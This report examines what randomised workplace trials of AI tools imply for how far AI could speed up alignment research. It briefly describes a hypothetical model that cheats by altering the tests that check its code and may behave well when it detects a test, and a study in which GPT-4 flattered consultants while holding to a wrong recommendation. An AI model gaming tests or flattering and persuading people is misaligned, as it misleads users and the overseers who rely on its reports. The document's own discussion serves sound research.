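# What Workplace AI Productivity Trials Show About Speeding Up AI Safety Research

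## What workplace trials measure and what safety research involves

Alignment research, one part of AI safety research, is work on making AI systems do what people intend and on finding out whether they do. Alignment researchers already use AI tools for much of their coding and reading, and some AI companies hope to hand a large share of the work to AI agents. OpenAI gives help with alignment as one reason for building an automated researcher in *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its researchers use AI. It also concedes there that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts share that doubt.

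The most careful evidence on how AI tools affect people's work comes from workplace trials. Since 2023, researchers have run these trials on people doing ordinary tasks with and without AI, but few of the participants were alignment researchers. Using the findings to estimate how much AI could speed up alignment research, and how it might affect the quality, requires knowing what the trials measured and what alignment researchers do day to day.

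### How a randomised trial works

Suppose a company gives a chatbot to every employee who asks for one, and a month later those employees are finishing more work than the rest. The chatbot may have helped, or the keenest employees may have asked first and would have finished more anyway. A randomised trial addresses the second explanation by choosing at random which people or tasks get the AI tool. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in skill, keenness and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If their average results then differ by more than chance would produce, the experimenter can attribute the difference to the tool.

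That comparison measures the effect of having access to the tool, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. If the tool cuts an hour's task by twenty minutes but only half the people who have it use it, the measured saving is ten minutes. If a quarter of the comparison group also use an equally helpful chatbot on their phones, the measured saving falls to five. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such contamination among the hazards of AI trials, along with spillovers between colleagues and models that change during the study.

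Many trials randomise people, so a customer support agent, for instance, either has the assistant for the length of the study or does not. This suits the study of whole jobs, because people have time to get used to the tool and change their habits around it. But people differ so much in how fast they work that a trial may need hundreds of them to detect a moderate effect.

The alternative is to randomise tasks. Each worker lists their jobs, and a coin toss decides whether they may use AI for each one. Each worker is compared with themselves, so a few dozen people may be enough if each brings plenty of tasks, which helps when the participants are scarce experts. But because the same person keeps switching between the two conditions, this design will tend to miss effects that build up slowly, such as a programmer losing track of how her own code works. It also depends on workers listing their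 jobs honestly, since they can leave off any they dread doing by hand.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced a more obvious version of that problem in a trial of software developers that began in August 2025 (METR, 2026). More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If AI helps those developers most, the trial will understate how much AI helps.

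### What the trials count

Timing a task requires deciding when it is finished. One programmer may stop the clock at the first version that runs and leave a colleague to fix the bugs. Another may spend the time she saved on polishing, so the product is better but the recorded time shows no gain. Times are comparable only when the products are about equally good. It is also hard to time someone who starts an AI agent and does something else while it runs.

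Output counts, such as tickets closed, lines of code and experiments run, are convenient because employers already log them. OpenAI admits that it can collect its own counts easily but doesn't know how closely they track research progress. A person can double a count by splitting the work into smaller pieces or by doing unnecessary work. The number of experiments a researcher runs also depends on how much computing power her employer has bought.

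For writing and analysis, experimenters often hire graders to score each piece of work without knowing whether its author had access to AI. Grades capture much that completion times and output counts miss. But graders also reward qualities they can see in a few minutes, such as tidy structure and fluent, confident prose, which language models produce whether or not the content is sound. Close agreement between two graders may therefore reflect only these surface qualities.

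Correctness is the strictest outcome and the best way to expose unnoticed errors, which are mistakes that survive the checks normally applied to the work. It can also reveal over-reliance, which means accepting AI output that the person could have found to be wrong. To distinguish over-reliance from ignorance, the experimenter needs some sign that the person could have caught the mistake, such as similar people getting the answer right without AI. However, measuring correctness requires someone to know the right answer beforehand, and the answer to a live research question is not yet known.

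### Speed gain and value gain

Even a perfect measurement of time doesn't show how much more useful a person has become. Speed gain is how much less time a given task takes with AI. Value gain is how much more useful work a person produces with AI, counting changes in which tasks they choose. The two differ because people do more of whatever a tool makes faster. METR (2026), reporting on a survey of technical workers, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. The speed gain is large because the dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, but the value gain is small because the project hardly needed one.

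In a separate note on how people shift between tasks, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (packaged changes to a program's code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day evenly between the two, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

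The old day's work used to take eight hours and would now take six, a 33% productivity gain. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, a 50% gain. The gain in value lies between the two, depending on how well extra pull requests make up for documents the engineer did not write. If value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

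These three figures are close together because AI only slightly changed the time tasks take. If the time for a pull request falls from five hours to one, the same arithmetic gives gains of 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. A worker could truthfully report the 200% gain, but her employer would get only 124% more value.

The ordering also assumes that people spend their time where it is most productive and know where AI helps them. If they misjudge where AI helps, the order can reverse. A trial with a fixed task list measures the speed gain on that list, so it matters whether the list resembles the work people did before AI or the work they choose now. METR suspects that the tasks in its developer trials fell between the two.

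### A week in alignment research

The value gain in alignment depends on what the work consists of, and Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a usable breakdown. O\*NET is a US database that divides about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its entries for computer scientists are too vague for tracking automation, so Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, made a more detailed list for AI companies. It has more than sixty tasks, drawn from the literature and from brainstorming, and groups them into six phases. OpenAI has since used the list to sort its researchers' requests to AI agents, and it labels the phases decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

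The list covers AI research in general, but it fits alignment research well enough. A hypothetical researcher works at an AI company whose model writes software. Users have found that the model sometimes cheats by altering the tests that check its code instead of fixing the code. Her team has prepared new training data that should stop this.

On Monday morning the team has to decide whether to spend the week on the cheating. The model also flatters its users, and another line of work has produced nothing for a month and may need dropping. The meeting takes an hour or two. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that decisions that depend on research taste take up a very small fraction of the time his field spends. A bad choice on Monday can waste all the work that follows, but a trial that weighted tasks by hours would give these decisions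 almost no weight.

Next she has to design an experiment. She settles on coding problems that the model can pass only by cheating, and plans to give them to it before and after the new training. In half the problems, the instructions will include a note that a person will review the work. She also has to define cheating, which takes longer than she expected.

On Tuesday she starts building several hundred problems, an isolated environment for the model to work in, and a script that scores the results. Small mistakes matter here. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a research agent that saves a test for scheming, the pursuit of a hidden goal, in a file called "scheming\_test.py". The model being tested could read the filename and behave well because of it.

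To run the experiment, she trains a copy of the model on the new data and tests both versions on the problems overnight. Epoch AI's list divides this phase into watching runs, keeping the hardware healthy and keeping the service to users reliable, and she does the first. If a fifth of the attempts time out and the script records each of them as "no cheating", the new model will seem to cheat less than it does unless she checks the runs.

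By Thursday she has results to analyse, and the cheating rate has dropped. She reads transcripts, the logs of what the model wrote and did, to work out whether it has stopped cheating or found a way to cheat that her script does not recognise, and whether it suspected it was being tested. She also considers whether the improvement would carry over to a different kind of task.

On Friday she has to report the result to the people who will decide whether to release the model. She must choose between writing "the model no longer cheats" and "we found less cheating on these problems". Her memo may become one item in an overall safety assessment, which is a judgement of how likely an AI system is to be safe, based on all available evidence.

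In practice, researchers work on several projects at once and go through the phases out of order, and some alignment researchers prove theorems and run no experiments. Not everyone divides the phases the same way, either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts writing code and collecting data as part of designing an experiment.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some of that week's work is easy to check, such as whether the scoring script handles a timed-out attempt properly. Whether the model has become more honest is harder to check. In 2024 Leike described a spectrum from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones, and Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute define the two ends. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, so people can verify the result and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy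 task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

A fuzzy task can be easy. People readily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though hardly anyone could write down what makes it one. The worrying fuzzy tasks are the hard-to-supervise ones, where human judgement of the result is systematically flawed.

Building and running are crisper tasks than deciding, but the division is not clean. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI system probes another for bad behaviour. Although this looks like a crisp task, someone or something has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the scenario and how to interpret the results, and those choices affect whether the experiment is meaningful.

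Alignment researchers also struggle to get safe feedback on their work, a difficulty that capabilities researchers mostly avoid. To make a model better at mathematics, a team trains it, tests it on problems with known answers, adjusts the training and repeats. The equivalent in alignment would be to give a powerful model real opportunities to do serious harm and watch what it does, which nobody can do safely. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note he wrote for colleagues at the same institute, suggests that this lack of safe feedback may be part of what makes a task fuzzy.

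Researchers therefore measure a proxy, such as a benchmark score, in place of the property they care about. In the invented week, the cheating rate on a few hundred problems stands in for honesty. The measured rate would also fall if the model got better at hiding its cheating. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research.

Leike is more hopeful, and points to several areas where researchers have made progress measurable. One is weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full ability of a stronger model. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, some of them wrong, and calculate the "performance gap recovered". If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% after training on correct answers and 75% after training on the weak model's answers, the figure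 is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. Anyone can check this figure, but it is of little use to alignment unless results from present-day models also hold when people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Whether they will is a fuzzy question. Another of Leike's examples is automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to lure a model into misbehaving and a second judges the transcript. He calls it very imperfect, but also the best alignment metric so far.

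### Why no trial answers the question directly

The most obvious mismatch is in the work, since answering customers or writing a consulting memo is not much like the week described above. The trials also mostly used older AI models. METR noted in May 2026 that, apart from its own two developer trials in 2025, most of the relevant experiments dated from 2024 or earlier, before AI systems could do much on their own. Repeating the experiments may also become more expensive as working without AI takes the comparison group increasing extra effort.

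Even with newer models and better-chosen participants, trials would still favour tasks with clear success criteria, because experimenters pick outcomes they can grade. A trial can establish fairly well whether AI helps people write a scoring script faster, but much less well whether they then draw the right conclusion from the scores. The gaps in the data that Chan and colleagues list as of March 2026 include whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do, and how often human reviewers miss errors that AI introduces.

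## Trials in customer support and writing: who gains most

Most early studies of AI at work found that weaker workers gained more than stronger ones. This narrowing of the gap between them is called skill compression. If the pattern held in alignment research, AI tools might turn newcomers into useful researchers much sooner. The best-documented case comes from customer support, where one company's records show in unusual detail who improved and how.

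### A chat assistant for support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions from small business owners by text chat. Most worked in the Philippines, for a large US software company or its contractors. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and the agent spent most of it diagnosing the problem. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some agents an AI assistant that followed the chat and suggested replies and help pages, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT by two years, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current AI.

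Most of the evidence comes from a staggered rollout rather than a randomised trial. Each agent needed a three-hour training session that only two people could run, and the company had a capped budget, so members of the same team started months apart. The researchers compared the change in each agent's results after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it. Managers chose who went first, and the agents they chose were already better, resolving 2.0 issues an hour beforehand against 1.7 for agents who never got the assistant. Without accounting for this difference, the estimated gain was 24%. It fell to 15%, or 0.30 more issues resolved an hour, when the researchers compared agents with their own earlier records and allowed for growing experience.

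The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, which gave similar results. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on who was in the pilot's control group, so they had to use all the other agents without the assistant as the comparison group.

The 15% gain came from shorter chats and from agents handling more chats at once. On average, customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved barely changed.

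The least skilled and least experienced agents gained the most. The researchers ranked agents by their speed, resolution rate and customer ratings before the assistant was introduced. With the assistant, the bottom fifth resolved 36% more issues an hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change. The researchers checked for regression to the mean, in which weak performers often improve and strong ones slip back without any help, and found little sign of it. Experience also mattered, even among agents of similar skill. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 issues an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 issues an hour in two months, compared with eight to ten months for those without it.

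Among the best agents, resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly, which a manager who watched only the average would have missed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the suggestions may have distracted these agents, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. The best agents still followed the suggestions more often over time, and their use rose as quickly as everyone else's. This looks like over-reliance, although the study can't show that an agent could have recognised when a suggestion was worse than her own reply.

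### What the assistant passed on

The usual explanation for skill compression is that the tool passes on the habits of the best workers. The firm that built the assistant trained it on past chats labelled with outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Good support agents have habits they would struggle to write down as rules, such as asking more questions before proposing a fix. A model can learn these habits from examples and suggest them to a new agent during a chat. The best agents gain little because they already work this way.

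The agents' messages fit this account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored how similar in meaning strong and weak agents' chats were, with 1 meaning identical. The score rose from 0.55 without the assistant to 0.61 with it. That rise is larger than it sounds, since strong agents' own chats from before and after they got the assistant scored only 0.67. The weaker agents' writing changed most. But the topics of the chats may also have shifted, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

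When software crashes took the assistant down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely. This suggests that they had learned something from it. But crashes were rare, so the estimates are rough, and the data for those hours cover how long chats took but not whether the customer's problem was solved.

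The assistant also needed enough examples to learn from. It shortened chats about moderately rare problems by 14%, chats about the rarest problems by 11%, and chats about payroll and accounts, which agents already knew well, by about 10%. When it had too few past chats on a topic, it made no suggestion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that good examples could become scarcer if the best agents stop working out their own solutions, though they did not see the assistant get worse during the study.

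### Writing with a chatbot

AI can also narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers without passing on anyone's skill. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports a randomised trial run early in 2023 with 453 professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Everyone did the first task unaided, and half could use ChatGPT for the second. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Experienced people in the same occupation graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

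The control group took 27 minutes on average. People with access to ChatGPT took 11 minutes less, or about 40%, and their grades were 18% higher. The gap between strong and weak writers also shrank. The correlation between a person's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 with ChatGPT, where 0 would mean that the first grade didn't help predict the second. Weak writers got better grades and finished sooner, while strong writers kept their grades and saved about ten minutes.

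Most people with access pasted in ChatGPT's text and changed little or nothing. Those who did edit it typically spent a few minutes, and longer editing didn't lead to higher grades. Their work also scored no better than raw ChatGPT output that the researchers gave to the graders. When nearly everyone hands in the same model's writing, their grades converge because the graders are mostly grading the model's output, but this doesn't make anyone a better writer.

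The tasks also suited a chatbot because they called for clear, generic prose and needed no inside knowledge or precise facts. Noy and Zhang considered requiring factual accuracy, but expected this to make the tasks artificial or the grading too expensive. Despite the 18% improvement, the writing may therefore have contained errors that the graders didn't look for.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested a newer model, from early 2025, on a wider range of work. Its *AI and the future of work* (2026) describes a pilot in which 500 people did one of four tasks with or without AI. Averaged over the tasks, quality was 25% higher with AI, but the time taken did not differ significantly. People who had to interpret information for others finished 42% sooner with AI, but their work was no better. On the most open-ended task, writing a strategic plan, AI made no significant difference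 to speed or quality.

Of the four tasks, planning is the closest to a research team's decision about what to work on, but its null result comes from a small pilot and is weak evidence. Human and AI graders also agreed least on the planning task, so noisy grading may have hidden a gain. AISI treats the results as preliminary and did not report whether weaker workers gained more.

A larger trial did address that question, using education as the measure of skill. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, studied a short report, and wrote back with a diagnosis and a proposal. Half had an AI assistant that ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, and had already been given the report.

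Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) With AI, the gap fell by about three quarters, to 0.14. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. They saved only about a minute on a task that took just under eleven minutes, so nearly all of the benefit was in quality.

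No one had trained this assistant on the recorded work of the people who did that task best. Evidently, a general-purpose model can narrow a performance gap without such training when the problem is self-contained. The assistant had all the information it needed, and the researchers knew the correct diagnosis because they had built the root cause into the problem.

### When stronger workers gain more

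*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice on a less tidy task, running a business. The randomised trial ran during 2023 with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half could ask for advice over WhatsApp from a GPT-4 assistant that had instructions about the Kenyan context, and the other half got a standard business training guide. The researchers then surveyed everyone about their revenue and profits for about two months.

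The researchers could not detect an average effect. But owners whose businesses had been below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, according to the version of the study in *Management Science*, while those above the median may have done over 15% better. These estimates are less certain than one for the whole sample because each uses only half of it, and the businesses' takings varied a lot. The difference between the two groups is the firmer result, and the researchers had planned to look for it before they had the data.

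The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and the groups differed in which ones they acted on. Struggling owners were especially likely to cut prices or spend more on advertising, which can lose money if it doesn't suit the business. Successful owners picked changes that fitted their circumstances. One found another source of power for blackouts, and another started using a new car wash detergent that was in demand. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to go with the AI.

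This result is strong evidence against the claim that AI always helps weaker workers most. In the writing trial, graders scored text that ChatGPT could write in full. In Kenya, the AI only gave advice, and business owners had to decide which parts to ignore. The customer support assistant had also been trained on chats from the same job, along with their outcomes, while GPT-4 had no comparable record of which advice had raised profits in Kenyan shops. Either difference could explain why AI didn't narrow the gap between weaker and stronger business owners, and the trial can't separate the two explanations. Cruces and colleagues cite another exception, a university debating competition in which the stronger debaters gained more from AI.

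Skill with AI may matter separately from skill at the job. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had 179 university students, mostly engineers, spend three days teaching themselves how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. In the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the others 48%. AI interaction competence, Anand and Idan's term for the ability to get useful output from a model, filter it and check it, predicted who gained most from ChatGPT, while grades and earlier knowledge of the subject did not.

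That finding is plausible but weakly supported. The paper lists this competence among those students assessed for themselves, but later says that the researchers inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to assess it. Also, twenty people in the comparison group dropped out before the exam, compared with nine in the ChatGPT group, so the two groups who sat it may no longer have been comparable.

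Anand and Idan also gave some of the beginners using ChatGPT a map of the topics to study and a sensible order for them. These students averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners who had only ChatGPT, and their scores were less spread out. The map seemed to help most where students were least skilled with AI, though the evidence for both effects was weak. If they are real, a page of expert guidance can partly make up for weaker users' lack of skill.

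### Whether people learn less

Even where AI raises a newcomer's output, it could slow her learning to become an expert. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial that Anthropic has also described on its website. They asked 52 software developers to write code with Trio, a programming library that was new to them and helps a program handle several operations at once. They randomly assigned who could use an AI assistant, then gave everyone a quiz to complete without AI.

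The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. The AI group finished the coding in about 23 minutes instead of 25, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Developers without AI ran into more errors specific to the library, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that working through these errors apparently helped them grasp the main ideas.

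Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Developers who handed over the whole task worked somewhat faster but learned least, while those who stayed engaged with the code as they used AI learned more. But the trial randomized only access to the assistant, and developers chose how to use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a comparison of trials like this one, points out that the difference in scores may therefore reflect who chose each style. For example, someone with little interest in the library would probably delegate more and learn less anyway.

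Trials have found opposite overall effects of AI help on people's later performance without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 people an AI assistant and found that their later scores without it were 0.27 standard deviations higher than those of the rest, with most of the gain remaining a week later. Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several trials with 1,222 participants and found that AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The effect varied with how people used the AI, and the pattern was similar in both studies. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, people who asked for explanations gained most, while people who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the harm fell mainly on people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

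Cruces and colleagues found something similar when they took the assistant away and asked people to explain the business problem again. Those who had been given AI did no worse than the control group, and the less educated among them did slightly better. Among people who had asked the assistant for a lot of help, those who had spent a long time on the original task and those who had rushed had handed in equally good answers, but the slower group scored far higher once the assistant was gone.

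The support agents' ability to keep their speed when the assistant crashed can be consistent with Shen and Tamkin's findings. The agents had months of practice and saw how a customer reacted to each suggestion they tried, whereas the developers had one short session. The measures also differ, since a support agent can get faster by remembering a good phrase, but the developers' quiz required them to understand why code fails.

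### What compression could mean for alignment research

Applying these trials to alignment research is a matter of inference.

On a hopeful reading, AI would let newcomers contribute sooner. A new member of the hypothetical team whose model cheats on coding tests might start by building test problems and writing the script that scores the model's attempts. People have already checked the team's old code, which comes with tests and reviewers' comments. An assistant that could draw on it might suggest recording timed-out attempts separately from honest ones, a habit she might otherwise learn only after getting a result wrong. She could run the script and see quickly whether it worked. Senior researchers would then spend less time teaching the basics. General-purpose models might provide some of this benefit even without the team's records, as the assistant in the Argentine trial did. Junior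 programmers have also gained more than senior ones in some software trials.

The less hopeful reading is that safety research lacks the clear labels available for support chats. Each chat ended within an hour or so, and the company knew whether the agent had solved the problem. No comparable label shows whether researchers were right to study cheating instead of flattery, or to conclude that a lower cheating rate means a more honest model. Senior researchers could create labels by rating old decisions and memos. But where a task is hard to supervise, a tool trained on those ratings would spread the raters' mistakes along with their skill.

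Old records may also be a poor guide to new models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the agents supported a fairly stable product, and that an assistant could promote outdated practices in settings that change quickly. Alignment researchers study systems that change with every release. The support assistant made no suggestion when it lacked examples, but a general chatbot will usually still give an answer.

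Even if AI helps newcomers produce good experiments, progress could still be limited by the supply of senior judgement. Suppose a senior researcher has ten hours a week to review her junior colleagues' work, and they finish five experiments a week. She can spend two hours on each. If AI lets them finish fifteen, she has 40 minutes for each, unless AI speeds up her reviewing as well. The extra experiments are useful only if someone can tell which results to believe. The Kenyan trial suggests that AI can supply plausible options to people who are bad at choosing between them.

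Reviewing might become harder as well as more rushed. A confused memo used to suggest that its author was confused, which helped reviewers decide what to read closely. AI assistance could make that sign less reliable, since in Noy and Zhang's trial ChatGPT removed most of the link between how well people wrote unaided and the grades their work received. The senior researcher might also come to rely too much on AI and accept suggestions that are only adequate, just as the best support agents did.

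The hopeful reading seems stronger for building and running experiments, where a newcomer can quickly find out that something is broken, while the other reading seems stronger for choosing and interpreting experiments. But people may learn to choose and interpret experiments partly by building and running them. A newcomer who delegates all her coding to AI might produce a working experiment in her first month, yet be slower to develop the debugging skill she would need to review anyone else's code. Shen and Tamkin measured learning after a single session, so their results don't show whether she would catch up.

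## The consulting experiment: faster work and confident wrong answers

In the customer support and writing trials, AI either improved the average person's work or left its quality about the same. An experiment with management consultants found that it can also make skilled people's work worse. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, on two realistic assignments. They worked faster on both than consultants without it. Their work was better on one assignment, but more of them got the wrong answer on the other.

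The researchers use the idea of a capability frontier to explain the contrast. The frontier is the boundary between tasks that people do better with AI help and tasks that they do worse with it. They call it jagged because two tasks that look equally hard can fall on opposite sides, even within the same project. A consultant therefore can't tell from a task's difficulty whether AI will help. To find out, someone has to compare people doing the task with and without AI.

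The experiment involved 758 consultants, about 7% of BCG's staff at their level. Each was randomly assigned a task and one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 after a short course of videos and documents on writing good prompts. Everyone first did a similar warm-up task without AI. They had reason to try hard, because BCG told supervisors which consultants had finished in the top fifth, and the bottom 5% lost a credit that counted towards their annual bonus.

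### Inside the frontier

The first assignment, given to 385 people, was to plan a new shoe for a neglected market. Its 18 subtasks included listing ten ideas, dividing the market into customer groups, drafting a press release and writing an inspiring memo to staff. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 could produce useful answers to such requests from simple prompts.

People with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks and worked 25.1% faster. The researchers timed people only up to the last subtask, which was designed to be too long for anyone to finish early. Business students graded each answer from 1 to 10 without being told who had used AI. The average grade was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the prompting course. Across both AI groups, the average grade was about 32% higher than without AI. This replaces the often-quoted 40% from the 2023 working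 paper.

The size of the improvement depended on who graded the answers. When GPT-4 graded them, it gave the unaided consultants much higher marks than the students had, and the gain fell to between 17% and 19%. Design students with footwear experience, who rated only the creativity of the shoe ideas, found a gain of 12% to 14%. But when three of them graded all 18 subtasks, the gain was larger than in the original grading. The improvement therefore looks real, but 32% isn't a precise measure of its size.

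Weaker consultants gained most, as in several trials in other jobs. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that consultants who scored in the bottom half on the warm-up task improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%. These figures compare people's warm-up grades with their later grades using AI, so some of the difference may be regression to the mean.

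### Outside the frontier

The other 373 consultants had to tell a company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth and suggest ways to improve that brand. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The researchers modeled the assignment on the business cases BCG uses in job interviews, because they wanted a problem that consultants would solve easily but GPT-4 would get wrong without a lot of guidance.

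The trap was that the spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed what the numbers meant. As an invented example, suppose Brand A's sales grew from $10 million to $14 million and Brand B's from $10 million to $12 million. Brand A looks like the better choice, but a manager mentions in an interview that $3 million of its sales came from a single order by a retailer that has since closed. Without that order, Brand A grew by 10%, half as fast as Brand B.

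GPT-4 could make mistakes even when a consultant gave it the instructions, the spreadsheet and the interviews. According to Harvard Business School, it processed the numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews. Most people who read the spreadsheet and interviews carefully would have found that point. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% gave the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also taken the prompting course. On average, access to AI lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives this as 19%, but relative to the success rate without AI, the drop is about 23%.

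The prompting course had slightly improved people's work on the shoe assignment but seemed to harm it on this one. The evidence for this harm is weaker than the evidence that GPT-4 itself did harm. If the course made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the two AI groups would still appear about 8% of the time. People who had taken the course also finished sooner, so it may have hurt their work by making them more willing to let GPT-4 do the analysis.

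A second set of graders, made up of BCG consultants and business students, scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. The researchers didn't tell them which brand was correct. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average score was 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the course.

AI raised the scores of wrong recommendations too. Among people without AI, wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 and right ones 6.0. Wrong recommendations written with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong ones written without it, or around 7. So a manager who judged by coherence would have preferred wrong answers written with AI to right answers written without it. The comparison is rough because only about 20 people got the case wrong without AI. They may also have been weaker writers than the people GPT-4 misled, many of whom would otherwise have solved the case.

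### Correct answers per hour

The consultants with AI spent less time on the case, so they might still have produced more correct answers in a working day. Dell'Acqua and colleagues don't report that figure, but we can estimate it roughly from their averages. People without AI took 2,260 seconds on average, or 3,600 / 2,260 = 1.59 cases an hour. They got 84.5% right, which works out to about 1.35 correct answers and 0.25 wrong ones an hour. GPT-4 cut the average time by 407 seconds, and GPT-4 with the prompting course cut it by 689. The last two rows of the table show the results of the same calculation for all three groups.

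| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time per case | 2,260 seconds | 1,853 seconds | 1,571 seconds |
| Coherence score (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Correct answers per hour (calculated) | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Wrong answers per hour (calculated) | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

The number of correct answers per hour barely changes. Almost all of the extra output is wrong answers, which more than double with GPT-4 and nearly quadruple with GPT-4 plus the course. If a wrong recommendation harms a client as much as a right one helps, the net benefit per hour falls from 1.10 correct answers to 0.80 with GPT-4 and 0.46 with GPT-4 plus the course.

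This calculation assumes that everyone in a group took the average time and could keep up the same speed case after case. It also leaves out the time needed to catch mistakes. Having a second consultant redo each case without AI would take about 38 minutes, while GPT-4 saved only 7 minutes, or about 11 with the course. A manager who counted finished cases would have seen a clear speed gain but not the errors.

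### Why people accepted the wrong answer

GPT-4's mistake did harm only because consultants accepted it. Most consultants working without GPT-4 solved the case, so many of those who got it wrong with GPT-4 could evidently have found the right answer themselves. This makes the result an unusually clear example of over-reliance.

Some people questioned GPT-4's answers, but this didn't always help. Walsh's MIT Sloan article *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to check GPT-4's recommendation on a case about a fictitious company's clothing brands. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants first pushed back, GPT-4 tended to produce more statistics supporting the same recommendation. When they challenged it further, it apologized, flattered them and assured them that its analysis had been thorough, but it kept the same conclusion.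 The logs don't show how many consultants would have found the right answer if GPT-4 had responded differently, but they suggest that asking a model to justify its answer is a poor substitute for going back to the interview notes.

People may also check less when they expect the AI to be right. In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua proposed a theory of why this happens and tested it on recruiters. In a simplified version of the theory, suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter. She can guarantee one by checking an application thoroughly, but the effort lowers her net benefit by 0.2.

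- If the AI is right 75% of the time, following it is worth 0.75 to her on average and checking is worth 0.8. She checks, and all her decisions are correct.
- If the AI is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85. She stops checking, and 15% of her decisions are wrong.

The better AI leads to worse decisions, even though the recruiter acts sensibly from her own point of view. Her employer bears most of the harm from the extra mistakes. In Dell'Acqua's full model, the strength of the AI's recommendation varies between candidates. The recruiter uses it to estimate the probability that a candidate is good, and checks only if that probability lies between C and 1 − C, where C represents the effort of checking. A more accurate AI pushes more of her estimates close to 0 or 1, so she checks fewer applications.

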